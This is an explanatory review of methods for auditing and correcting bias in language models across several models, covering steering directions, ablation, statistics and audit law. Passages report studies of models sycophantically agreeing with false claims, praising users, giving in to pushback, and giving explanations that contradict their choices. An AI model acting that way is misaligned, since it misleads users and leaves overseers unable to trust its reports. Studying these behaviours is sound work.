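*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether a bias correction found in one model works in another. It studied Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and covered four kinds of bias, including social stereotypes and a preference for the first option in a list. For social bias, one prompt in a pair stated that demographic information is a useful guide to people's behaviour, and the other stated that it is unreliable. The bias direction was the difference in the model's average activity between the two prompts.

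A classifier trained to tell such prompts apart in one model was right 49.7% of the time in the other, no better than chance. The two models' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. But the comparison used no learned translation between the models, and both models' streams are 8,192 numbers wide. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in magnitude, so these results would be expected even if the models worked identically.

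When Huang and colleagues steered Qwen and Llama, each with its own directions, bias fell by 26–32% in both models and followed similar curves as the steering got stronger. They suggest that the models share a functional organisation. However, random directions also reduced bias, and the learned ones reduced it by only 1.6% more. Directions for one kind of bias also worked about as well on the other kinds. General disturbance to the models could therefore explain most of the similarity. The side effects differed greatly. Correcting judgement biases lowered Qwen's scores on tests of general ability by 19 points, while steering lowered Llama's by less than one point on average.

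Even within one model, how well steering vectors line up is an unreliable guide to whether steering will work. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested steering meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what determined its answer. A vector from one set of questions also worked on a second set, although it did not line up with the second set's own vector. In Qwen-3.5 9B, by contrast, vectors for different cues lined up moderately well (0.30–0.64), but steering had no effect. The mismatched vectors came from very early layers, so depth may explain part of the mismatch.

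### Repeating the procedure on hiring bias

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) provide the best evidence that a procedure can work across models. They had four open models screen job applicants who differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In simple tests, this instruction kept the racial gap in interview rates to about 2 percentage points or less. After they added a company's name, location and culture description, all four models favoured Black candidates, in one case by 11 points.

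Prompts are the easiest correction to copy between models, but this prompt failed in all four models when the context changed. Sivakumar and colleagues also found that debiasing prompts had inconsistent effects on Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models. None of the prompts reliably stopped a model's original biases from carrying over into its prompted answers.

Karvonen and Marks then corrected the models internally. Using a separate set of synthetic scenarios, they computed each model's average activity for Black and for White people. The difference, after rescaling, gave a race direction u of length 1. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Each activation x then becomes

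x′ = x − (x·u − b)·u,

which puts every applicant at the same neutral point along u and leaves the rest of the activation alone. They did the same for gender, and applied both edits at every token in every layer.

The gap fell below 2.5 points in all four models, and usually below 1. The loss of accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied more. It was 0.10 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 in Gemma-3 12B.

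In early trials, setting the position along u to zero instead of the midpoint worked in Mistral and Gemma-2, but Gemma-3 could no longer give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be responsible. A team that tried only setting it to zero could have wrongly concluded that Gemma-3's hiring bias doesn't depend on a race direction.

Other methods described as general have been tested less. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) presents its method as independent of architecture but applies it to only one model, which makes predictions from tables of data.

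### How one correction can fix two mechanisms

The invented models A and B, which have the same 8-point dialect gap, show why a correction that works in several models doesn't prove that they share a mechanism. Suppose each model's stream has one axis for race and one for simplicity, with a dialect letter at (1, 1) and its standard English version at (0, 0). Model A takes off 8 points per unit of race, and model B takes off 8 points per unit of simplicity.

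If a researcher finds the direction by comparing dialect letters with standard ones, it points along both axes. Moving every letter to the midpoint puts both versions at (0.5, 0.5). Each model then penalises both versions by 4 points, so the same procedure closes both gaps even though the models use different information.

If the researcher instead finds the direction by comparing names that differ only in the race they signal, the direction points along the race axis alone. The edit then moves the dialect letter to (0.5, 1) and the standard one to (0.5, 0). The gap closes in A but stays at 8 points in B.

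Karvonen and Marks's directions came from synthetic scenarios that signalled race through names, which makes them closer to the second case. They also tested anonymised résumés that listed membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges, and the directions from names reduced that gap too. This is fairly good evidence that all four models use something closely tied to race. It is not evidence of where they use it, because an edit at every layer would block a race signal anywhere in the model.

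### Sycophancy in several models

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure in three models for three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. For each behaviour, they subtracted the model's average activity without it from the average activity with it, then steered the model along the difference, one layer at a time. The table gives the average change in the target behaviour's frequency, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

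| Model | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Each direction changed its own behaviour far more than the other two, so the three behaviours were separable in every model. The Strength of the effect varied between models, and praise was the easiest behaviour to change in LLaMA but the hardest in the smaller Qwen.

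Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" as a single behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this worked because a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with the directions for each separate behaviour, so steering along it shifts several of them at once. The direction that closed the gap in both A and B worked for the same reason.

Chen and colleagues repeated their search for opinion heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. As in Llama, the opinion reached the end of the prompt several layers before the model retrieved an answer. But the signal was spread across more heads in Mistral and Gemma. On questions where the model always followed the opinion, patching four heads cut the rate to 13.5% in Llama, while patching ten cut it to only 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. A rule such as "correct the top four heads" would therefore transfer less well than the method for finding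 the heads.

In Llama, eight of the ten strongest attention heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming its letter, but only four did when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Some of the new heads seemed to suppress the original answer. Mistral also used a largely different set of heads for that question. A correction for stated opinions could therefore fail when the user only expresses doubt, even in the model it was developed on.

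### Pruning that worked best on its own prompts

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, found a similar limit for racial bias in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only model they tested. Their main prompts asked how much to offer a seller whose name was typical of either Black or white Americans. They looked for neurons or attention heads that mattered more for the Black names and set them to zero. The table shows the remaining gap in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning lower offers to Black sellers.

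| Prompts used to choose what to remove | Gap after removing neurons | Gap after removing heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same purchase prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Nine other purchase prompts | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine prompts about services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The study described in Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models—and Who Should Be Held Accountable* concludes that racial bias is partly specific to context, and that the law should therefore put responsibility on the companies that deploy a model for a particular use. The article lists hiring among the contexts tested, but the study's four scenarios were purchases, services, activities and finance.

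The number of neurons or heads removed could explain part of this pattern. To build the more general sets, Ma and colleagues kept only the neurons or heads selected on all nine prompts, so these sets were smaller. Removing fewer of them would probably change the bias less, even if the bias worked the same way in every context. Removing equal numbers of neurons would separate this effect from a real difference between contexts.

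The selection rule is also weak. It selected neurons in the top 40% for Black names unless they were also in the top 35% for white names. If changing the name barely alters the ranking, most of the selected neurons would be those ranked between 35% and 40% for both groups.

Karvonen and Marks's result makes a purely context-specific explanation less likely, because the directions they derived from synthetic scenarios also worked on real résumés. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different models and tasks and found opposite biases. But a legal rule about developers in general needs more evidence than results from one pruning method in one Llama model.

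### When removing the "stereotype neurons" does nothing

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* reports a correction that failed in both models tested, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. A classifier learned to tell stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones by the activity of attention heads, with accuracies of about 73% and 80%. Removing the most useful 5% or so of the neurons from the classifier's input reduced its accuracy to chance. But zeroing 400 such neurons in the running model hardly changed the model's preferences. The StereoSet score, for which 50% means no preference, went from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2 and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama.

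The proposed explanation is redundancy, meaning that several components supply the same bias signal. For example, if a stream holds the four numbers (1.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3) and the bias signal is the average of the first two, the signal is 1.0. Ablating neurons that contribute (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) leaves (0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3), so the signal is still 0.5 because of what other components contribute. In a real model, heads in later layers could also add the signal back, because they can read it from the original words.

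Redundancy may partly explain this, but the actual reductions were far smaller than in the example. They were about 2% of the amount by which GPT-2's preference exceeded 50%, and 7% for Llama. The neurons may also have had little to do with the preference. In GPT-2, a classifier given only the initial word embeddings also reached 73%, so the information may mostly identify which words are in the sentence, such as "dirty" or "clean".

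### No usable direction for giving in to pushback

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction before attempting any correction. They challenged correct answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B in four ways. Overall, the models switched to a wrong answer at nearly the same rate (41.8% for Qwen and 43.1% for Llama), but they differed in how often particular challenges changed their answers. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 49.7% of Qwen's answers and 37.8% of Llama's, while saying that the answer was upsetting changed 37.7% of Qwen's and 52.4% of Llama's.

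They then tested whether activity just before the second answer predicted whether the model would give in. Their score is the chance that a case where it gave in ranks above one where it held firm, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a pilot on Qwen, the direction scored 0.81 on the examples used to find it. In the full experiment, the best scores on questions left out of the search were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 minimum they had set in advance for a usable direction. The same method scored a perfect 1.0 at detecting whether the prompt contained any pushback, so it could find a strong signal when there was one.

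If Aamir and Bin Adil had scored only the examples used in the search, they could have reported that the procedure worked in both models. Their negative result is also narrow, because they tested one position in the prompt, one direction at a time and two very small models, and did not steer either model. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues did find attention heads that contribute to the model giving in when asked "Are you sure?" They patched heads one at a time instead of looking for a single direction in the whole residual stream.

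## Choosing and comparing models in a bias audit

Aamir and Bin Adil's negative result comes from two very small models, and it is unclear which other models it applies to. An auditor can avoid this uncertainty by deciding what the audit should show, then choosing models that can show it.

| Claim | What to test |
|---|---|
| This product treats two groups differently | The exact product and version, with its real instructions and settings |
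| This model's bias comes from a particular cue | That model, with several cues, wordings and tasks |
| This training recipe produces the mechanism | Several models trained on the recipe with different seeds |
| Language models in general have the mechanism | Models from many unrelated families |

Current audit rules concern only the first kind of claim. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the tool every year, normally on data from its real use, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, along with each group's impact ratio (for selection, its rate divided by that of the most selected group).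 The law doesn't require employers to act on the results, and the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that a state audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective". *Article 10* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data sets for likely biases, in view of the system's intended purpose. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. None of these provisions requires a comparison with other models or a search for the mechanism behind a bias. If the letters to models A and B came from two racial groups, both models would have an impact ratio of 0.87 (52/60), and an audit based on selection rates and impact ratios could not tell them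 apart.

Even the exact version can be hard to establish. Bolzoni and Capraro could find out only that Microsoft Copilot was using a model from the GPT-5 family. Their tests of Claude Fable 5 stopped halfway when the US government suspended access to it in June 2026, and resumed after access returned on 1 July. To check whether the model had changed, they compared 25 answers from before the suspension with 25 from after it for each of the two unfinished questions. The answers to one question were all identical, and those to the other did not differ significantly. Auditors could repeat a fixed set of prompts whenever a product may have changed, although 25 answers would miss a small change.

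### How many models a general claim needs

Suppose a share p of all language models lacks some mechanism. The chance that n independently sampled models all have it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the share that lacks the mechanism:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Models tested, all with the mechanism | Share of models that could still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
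| 3 | up to 63% |
| 6 | up to 39% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 29 | up to 10% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

Trinley and colleagues found in six models that recency was separate from the other two ways of choosing a pronoun. Even if those six were a random sample, the result could still fail in up to 39% of models, at 95% confidence. Karvonen and Marks's correction worked in four models, so by the same calculation it could fail in up to 53%.

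The formula also assumes a defined population. "All language models" could mean every published model, or only the few dozen that most people use, in which case an auditor could test most of them directly. Researchers usually choose models because they are open, popular and small enough to run. No formula corrects for this selection, because the models they leave out may differ systematically from those they test.

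### Why ten models are not ten independent observations

Models share training text, designs and sometimes weights, so testing a second model often adds less information than testing the first. If every pair of models has the same correlation ρ, then for estimating an average effect, n models are worth

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten models are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Three are worth 1.5, and no number of them can be worth more than 2 (1/ρ).

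*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies this reasoning to five models that classified software. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, which made the five models equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. Choosing models from different developers does not remove the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the same formula, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

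Evidence conflicts on whether models from the same developer make especially similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had 15 models make rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs. The average correlation was 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less affected by extreme values.

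These figures show that dependence can be strong, but an auditor can't use them directly in the formula. They describe whether models make errors on the same questions, which happens partly because some questions are hard for every model. To make a claim about an average mechanism, the auditor needs a different correlation, one that measures how much more the sampled models resemble each other than they resemble other models. None of these four studies measured that for a bias mechanism.

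*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) compared behaviour within and between developers by giving 18 models from six developers multiple-choice passages that tested traits such as sycophancy and overconfidence. For 14 traits where one end of the scale was clearly worse, it ranked the five developers that appeared in every test. The rankings agreed fairly well across traits, scoring 0.527 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is identical rankings. Anthropic's models usually showed the least of the undesirable trait and Meta's the most.

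Bosnjakovic describes the 14 traits as having little in common, but five are forms of sycophancy and two are the same trait with its scale reversed. The rankings are therefore not 14 separate pieces of evidence, and the reported p-value of 0.000006 is too small.

Models from one developer can also differ greatly. One example is false balance, which means treating both sides of an issue as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Anthropic's three models differed by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while Meta's differed by 0.89. Meta had the worst average, but mainly because of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored better than every Anthropic model.

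The published figures allow a rough estimate of ρ. The standard deviation between developers' averages was between 0.84 and 2.09 times the typical standard deviation among one developer's models. Each average covers about three models, so a third of the variance within developers also appears in the variance between their averages. If k is the ratio of the two standard deviations, the correlation between models from one developer is about

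ρ = (k² − 1/3) / (k² + 2/3),

which gives 0.27 for false balance and 0.80 for deferring to a user's moral views. These are very uncertain with so few models, but they suggest that the value of a second model from the same developer depends heavily on the trait.

Dependence between models also raises the upper bound on the share that lack a mechanism. If ten models come from four families, and members of a family always share the mechanism, the ten provide only four independent tests, and the bound is 53% instead of 26%. An auditor should therefore add new families before more sizes or versions of families already in the sample. A model distilled into a Llama base shouldn't count as a new family just because another company released it.

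### How much measurement alone changes the results

Two models can also seem to differ because of how the auditor asks the questions. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models whether they agreed with each of 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent wordings of the question. In 17.1% of the 1,600 model-stereotype pairs, the answer changed at least once.

Some of those answers would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. On a smaller set of 320 combinations, 10.5% of the answers changed across three wordings, and 6.3% changed when the same question was asked three times. Wording therefore added about 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7.5. An audit that compares wordings without repeating any of them would attribute all the variation to wording.

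Wording had a larger effect on the models' overall scores. Across the five wordings, the share of stereotypes each model endorsed varied by 5 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B and 14 points for LLaMA-3 70B. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same, so comparing models is safer than relying on any one score, as long as every model gets the same wording.

Changing the task format affected the models' order more. Gan and colleagues converted the same 200 stereotypes into four formats, three of them modelled on standard bias benchmarks. Nine of the 28 model pairs changed order at least once, and in five of those pairs the difference was statistically clear in both directions. Whether one model is more biased than another can therefore depend on the task format.

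Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, studied one such choice of format in 19 open models. A question can concern one person ("Should the school hire Mary?") or ask for a choice between two ("Who should be hired? A: Mary, B: James"). Their score is 0 if the model treats the groups equally and 1 if it always favours a particular group. The table gives the size of this score in four models for two kinds of question. The first kind was about giving someone an advantage, and in side-by-side comparisons the models favoured women. The second was about who was likely to have made a toxic statement, and in side-by-side comparisons the models chose men more often.

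| Model | Advantage, one at a time | Advantage, side by side | Toxic statement, one at a time | Toxic statement, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.97 |

Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 look almost identical when they choose between two people who might have made a toxic statement, but very different when they judge one person at a time. An auditor who used only the first format would conclude that the two models behave alike.

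Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that side-by-side questions reveal hidden discrimination. These questions do reveal a preference, but they can exaggerate its strength. Suppose a model rates Mary 5.1 out of 10 and James 5.0, and would hire anyone rated above 4. It says "yes" to each of them separately, which gives a bias score of 0, but always picks Mary over James, which gives a score of 1. Side-by-side questions are appropriate for auditing a tool that ranks applicants, and separate questions for one that checks each applicant against a fixed standard. The two formats gave similar results when the question contained enough information to determine the right answer.

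Asking a model to reason step by step had a similarly large effect. On a test of stereotypes from Reddit, GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.77 in the side-by-side format when it reasoned first and 0.00 when it had to answer immediately. The zero may not mean that the preference disappeared, because every pair appeared in both orders and a model that always chose "A" would also score 0.

### Items are also a sample

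*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) scored ten open models on 362 English test items and on translations of those items into seven languages. In all 70 combinations of model and translated language, the model preferred the stereotyped answer less strongly than it did in English. Treating these results as 70 independent confirmations would count the same evidence several times, because all ten models were tested on the same translations and an odd translation could affect all of them.

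Kumar averaged the ten models' results for each item and treated the items as the sample. Kumar also reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back, to measure how much the score changed when only the wording did. Only the Hindi, Swahili and Korean scores fell clearly further than the score for the reworded English. Spanish showed no reliable difference.

Matching two models on average bias is not enough, because they could still prefer different stereotypes. Item scores in English correlated at 0.48 with scores for the same items after rewording, but at only 0.23 with scores after translation. A model could therefore have nearly the same average in two languages while preferring different stereotypes in each, and the same could happen with two models in one language.

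Kumar tested how small a difference the method could detect by adding artificial shifts of known size to data that had no real shift. With about 360 items, the test detected a shift of 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale 94% of the time, a shift of 0.04 70% of the time, and a shift of 0.02 19% of the time. Detecting 0.02 reliably would take about 850 items. An audit that finds no difference between two models should report a check of this kind, because the test may have been too weak to detect one.

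### A step-by-step design

The following design tests whether models with the same bias also share its mechanism.

1. Match the models on the output pattern. Compare their scores for each group, format and item as well as overall, then repeat the comparison on new items, since some of the original similarity may be luck.
2. Write down the rival mechanisms and what each one predicts. For dialect bias, names in standard English letters should affect only a model that uses inferred race, and simpler standard English only one that uses sentence complexity. The plan should also say how large an effect would count.
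3. Run the same cue ablations on every model. Include one that removes both cues, in case either is enough to produce the bias. Use more than one signal for each group, because different signals can reverse the direction of a gap.
4. Run the same component ablations on every model with open weights. The search procedure should be the same, not the head numbers. Choose the components on one set of prompts and test them on another. Matching the dose and checking for backup heads keeps differences in the tool from looking like differences between models.
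5. Add controls. For component ablation, remove several random sets of parts of the same number and type, and measure general ability. For cue ablation, make an edit of similar size that should not matter, such as replacing one name with another that signals the same race, gender and class.
6. Vary the wording and repeat identical prompts. Where several training seeds of a model exist, test those too.
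7. Test whether the ablation's effect differs between the models, which statisticians call a model-by-ablation interaction.
8. Report every model separately. If removing racial wording closes the 8-point gap in A and leaves it unchanged in B, the average falls from 8 to 4, which describes neither model.

### Testing the interaction

For two models, the interaction is

(gap in A before − gap in A after) − (gap in B before − gap in B after).

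Removing racial wording from the letters gives (8 − 0) − (8 − 8) = 8 points.

A significant effect in one model and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the models differ, though this is a common mistake. Suppose an ablation reduces the gap by 5 points in one model and by 3 in another, each with a standard error of 2. Only the first reduction is significant, but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, so there is no good evidence that the models differ.

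The interaction usually needs more data than the original gap. Assume that recommendation rates are near 50%, that every letter appears in every version, and that a model's decisions on two versions of a letter have a correlation of 0.5. The cue edit changes only the dialect letters, so each model's reduction compares two versions of the same n letters, with a variance of 2 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.5) / n. Adding the variances for two models gives

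standard error of the interaction = √(0.5 / n).

With 600 letters, the standard error is 2.9 points, and the test would detect an 8-point interaction about 80% of the time. Detecting a 4-point interaction that often would take about 2,400 letters. Component ablation can also change decisions on the standard English letters, which roughly doubles the number of letters needed.

The same calculation shows that models are hard to match. With 600 letters, the difference between two models' gaps has a margin of error of about 5.7 points, so two models with measured gaps of 8 points could easily have true gaps of 10 and 6.

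Matching models on their initial gap is still worthwhile because it makes the interaction easier to interpret. If an ablation reduces one model's gap from 8 to 4 and another's from 4 to 2, there is an interaction on the absolute scale, because the reductions differ by 2 points, but not on the relative scale, because both gaps are halved. When the gaps start out equal, the reductions differ on both scales or on neither.

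### Objections to comparing many models

Cost is the most practical objection to testing more models. Marcuzzi and colleagues generated 25 answers to every prompt and left out closed models because testing them on that scale would have cost too much. The objection is less serious because the models' results are not independent. If their correlation is 0.5, going from three models to ten raises the effective number of models only from 1.5 to 1.8. Carefully testing a few models from unrelated families is usually a better use of money than testing many closely related ones.

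Studying many models leaves less time to understand each one, so it makes sense to begin with one model. Checking a mechanism in other models takes less work than discovering it. If a team predicts from a detailed study that simpler sentences will lower an applicant's chances, it can test that prediction in five other models without mapping their circuits. These tests could miss a mechanism that no one has thought of, so a model that doesn't fit any of the predictions should get its own detailed study.

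Closed weights are harder to work around. The amended AI Act requires the original provider of a system to give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation" to a company that turns it into a high-risk system. The rule doesn't specifically mention weights, and it helps that company, not outside researchers. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

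Asking a closed model to explain its answer is a poor substitute for access to its internals. When Gan and colleagues required both a choice and an explanation, they disagreed in 34.2% of responses, usually because the model chose the stereotyped answer but did not endorse it in the explanation. In tests by Marcuzzi and colleagues, some of Llama 3.1 70B's responses described the choice as random. But on questions about giving someone an advantage, the model chose the same group about 90% of the time when the options swapped places, compared with 50% expected by chance.

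Auditors can run the same cue ablations on open and closed models to check whether a closed model responds like a well-studied open one. General claims about components are still limited to open models, which may not be representative.

Finally, comparing more models produces more false differences. Ten models form 45 pairs, so four ablations require 180 pairwise tests. Even if all ten models worked identically, about nine of those tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Kumar corrected for multiple testing across 70 combinations of model and language, and 28 of the 70 drops remained significant. Bosnjakovic required a difference to be significant after correction and at least 0.2 standard deviations in size. That rule is still too lenient, as the paper partly acknowledges, because it treats hundreds of answers from three or four models as independent evidence about a developer.

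A better approach is to first test whether each ablation's effect varies across the ten models by more than sampling error would explain. This takes four tests instead of 180 pairwise ones. The auditor then compares individual models only where the overall test finds a difference, and still adjusts for the number of comparisons.

### A design for a small budget

When an audit has a small budget, varying the wording of the prompts is better than asking many questions in one format. Gan and colleagues tested this by drawing samples of 200 responses per model from their full data and comparing each sample's scores with the average over 360 prompt templates. The templates covered 18 conditions, such as a different task, role or tone.

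| How the 200 responses were spread | Average error in the bias score | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| 4 conditions | 6.28 points | 12.1% |
| 9 conditions | 3.80 points | 8.1% |
| 18 conditions | 1.85 points | 5.7% |
| At random over all templates | 1.86 points | 4.8% |

Spreading the responses cut the error by more than 80% at no extra cost, and random selection worked about as well as careful balancing. The errors are measured against the average over the same templates, so they don't show how well these designs would predict behaviour in a real product.

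For the dialect example, a reduced audit could use three models from unrelated families and 600 letters spread over about 30 wordings. Each letter would appear in five versions:

- standard English
- dialect
- dialect without the wording that signals race
- dialect with its sentence complexity matched to the standard version
- standard English with an irrelevant edit

That makes 9,000 prompts (3 × 600 × 5), plus some extra calls to repeat identical prompts. The wording of each letter should be the same for every model, so that effects of wording aren't mistaken for differences between models. If one of the three models has open weights, the team can run the component ablations and random controls on that model alone.

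If even this exceeds the budget, the team should drop the third model before dropping the irrelevant edit or either rival cue. Two models are enough to find a difference in mechanism, but without the edit and both cues the team couldn't tell what caused it. If all three models respond to the same cue, the team should name them and limit its conclusion to them, since up to 63% of other models could work differently even if the three were independent.
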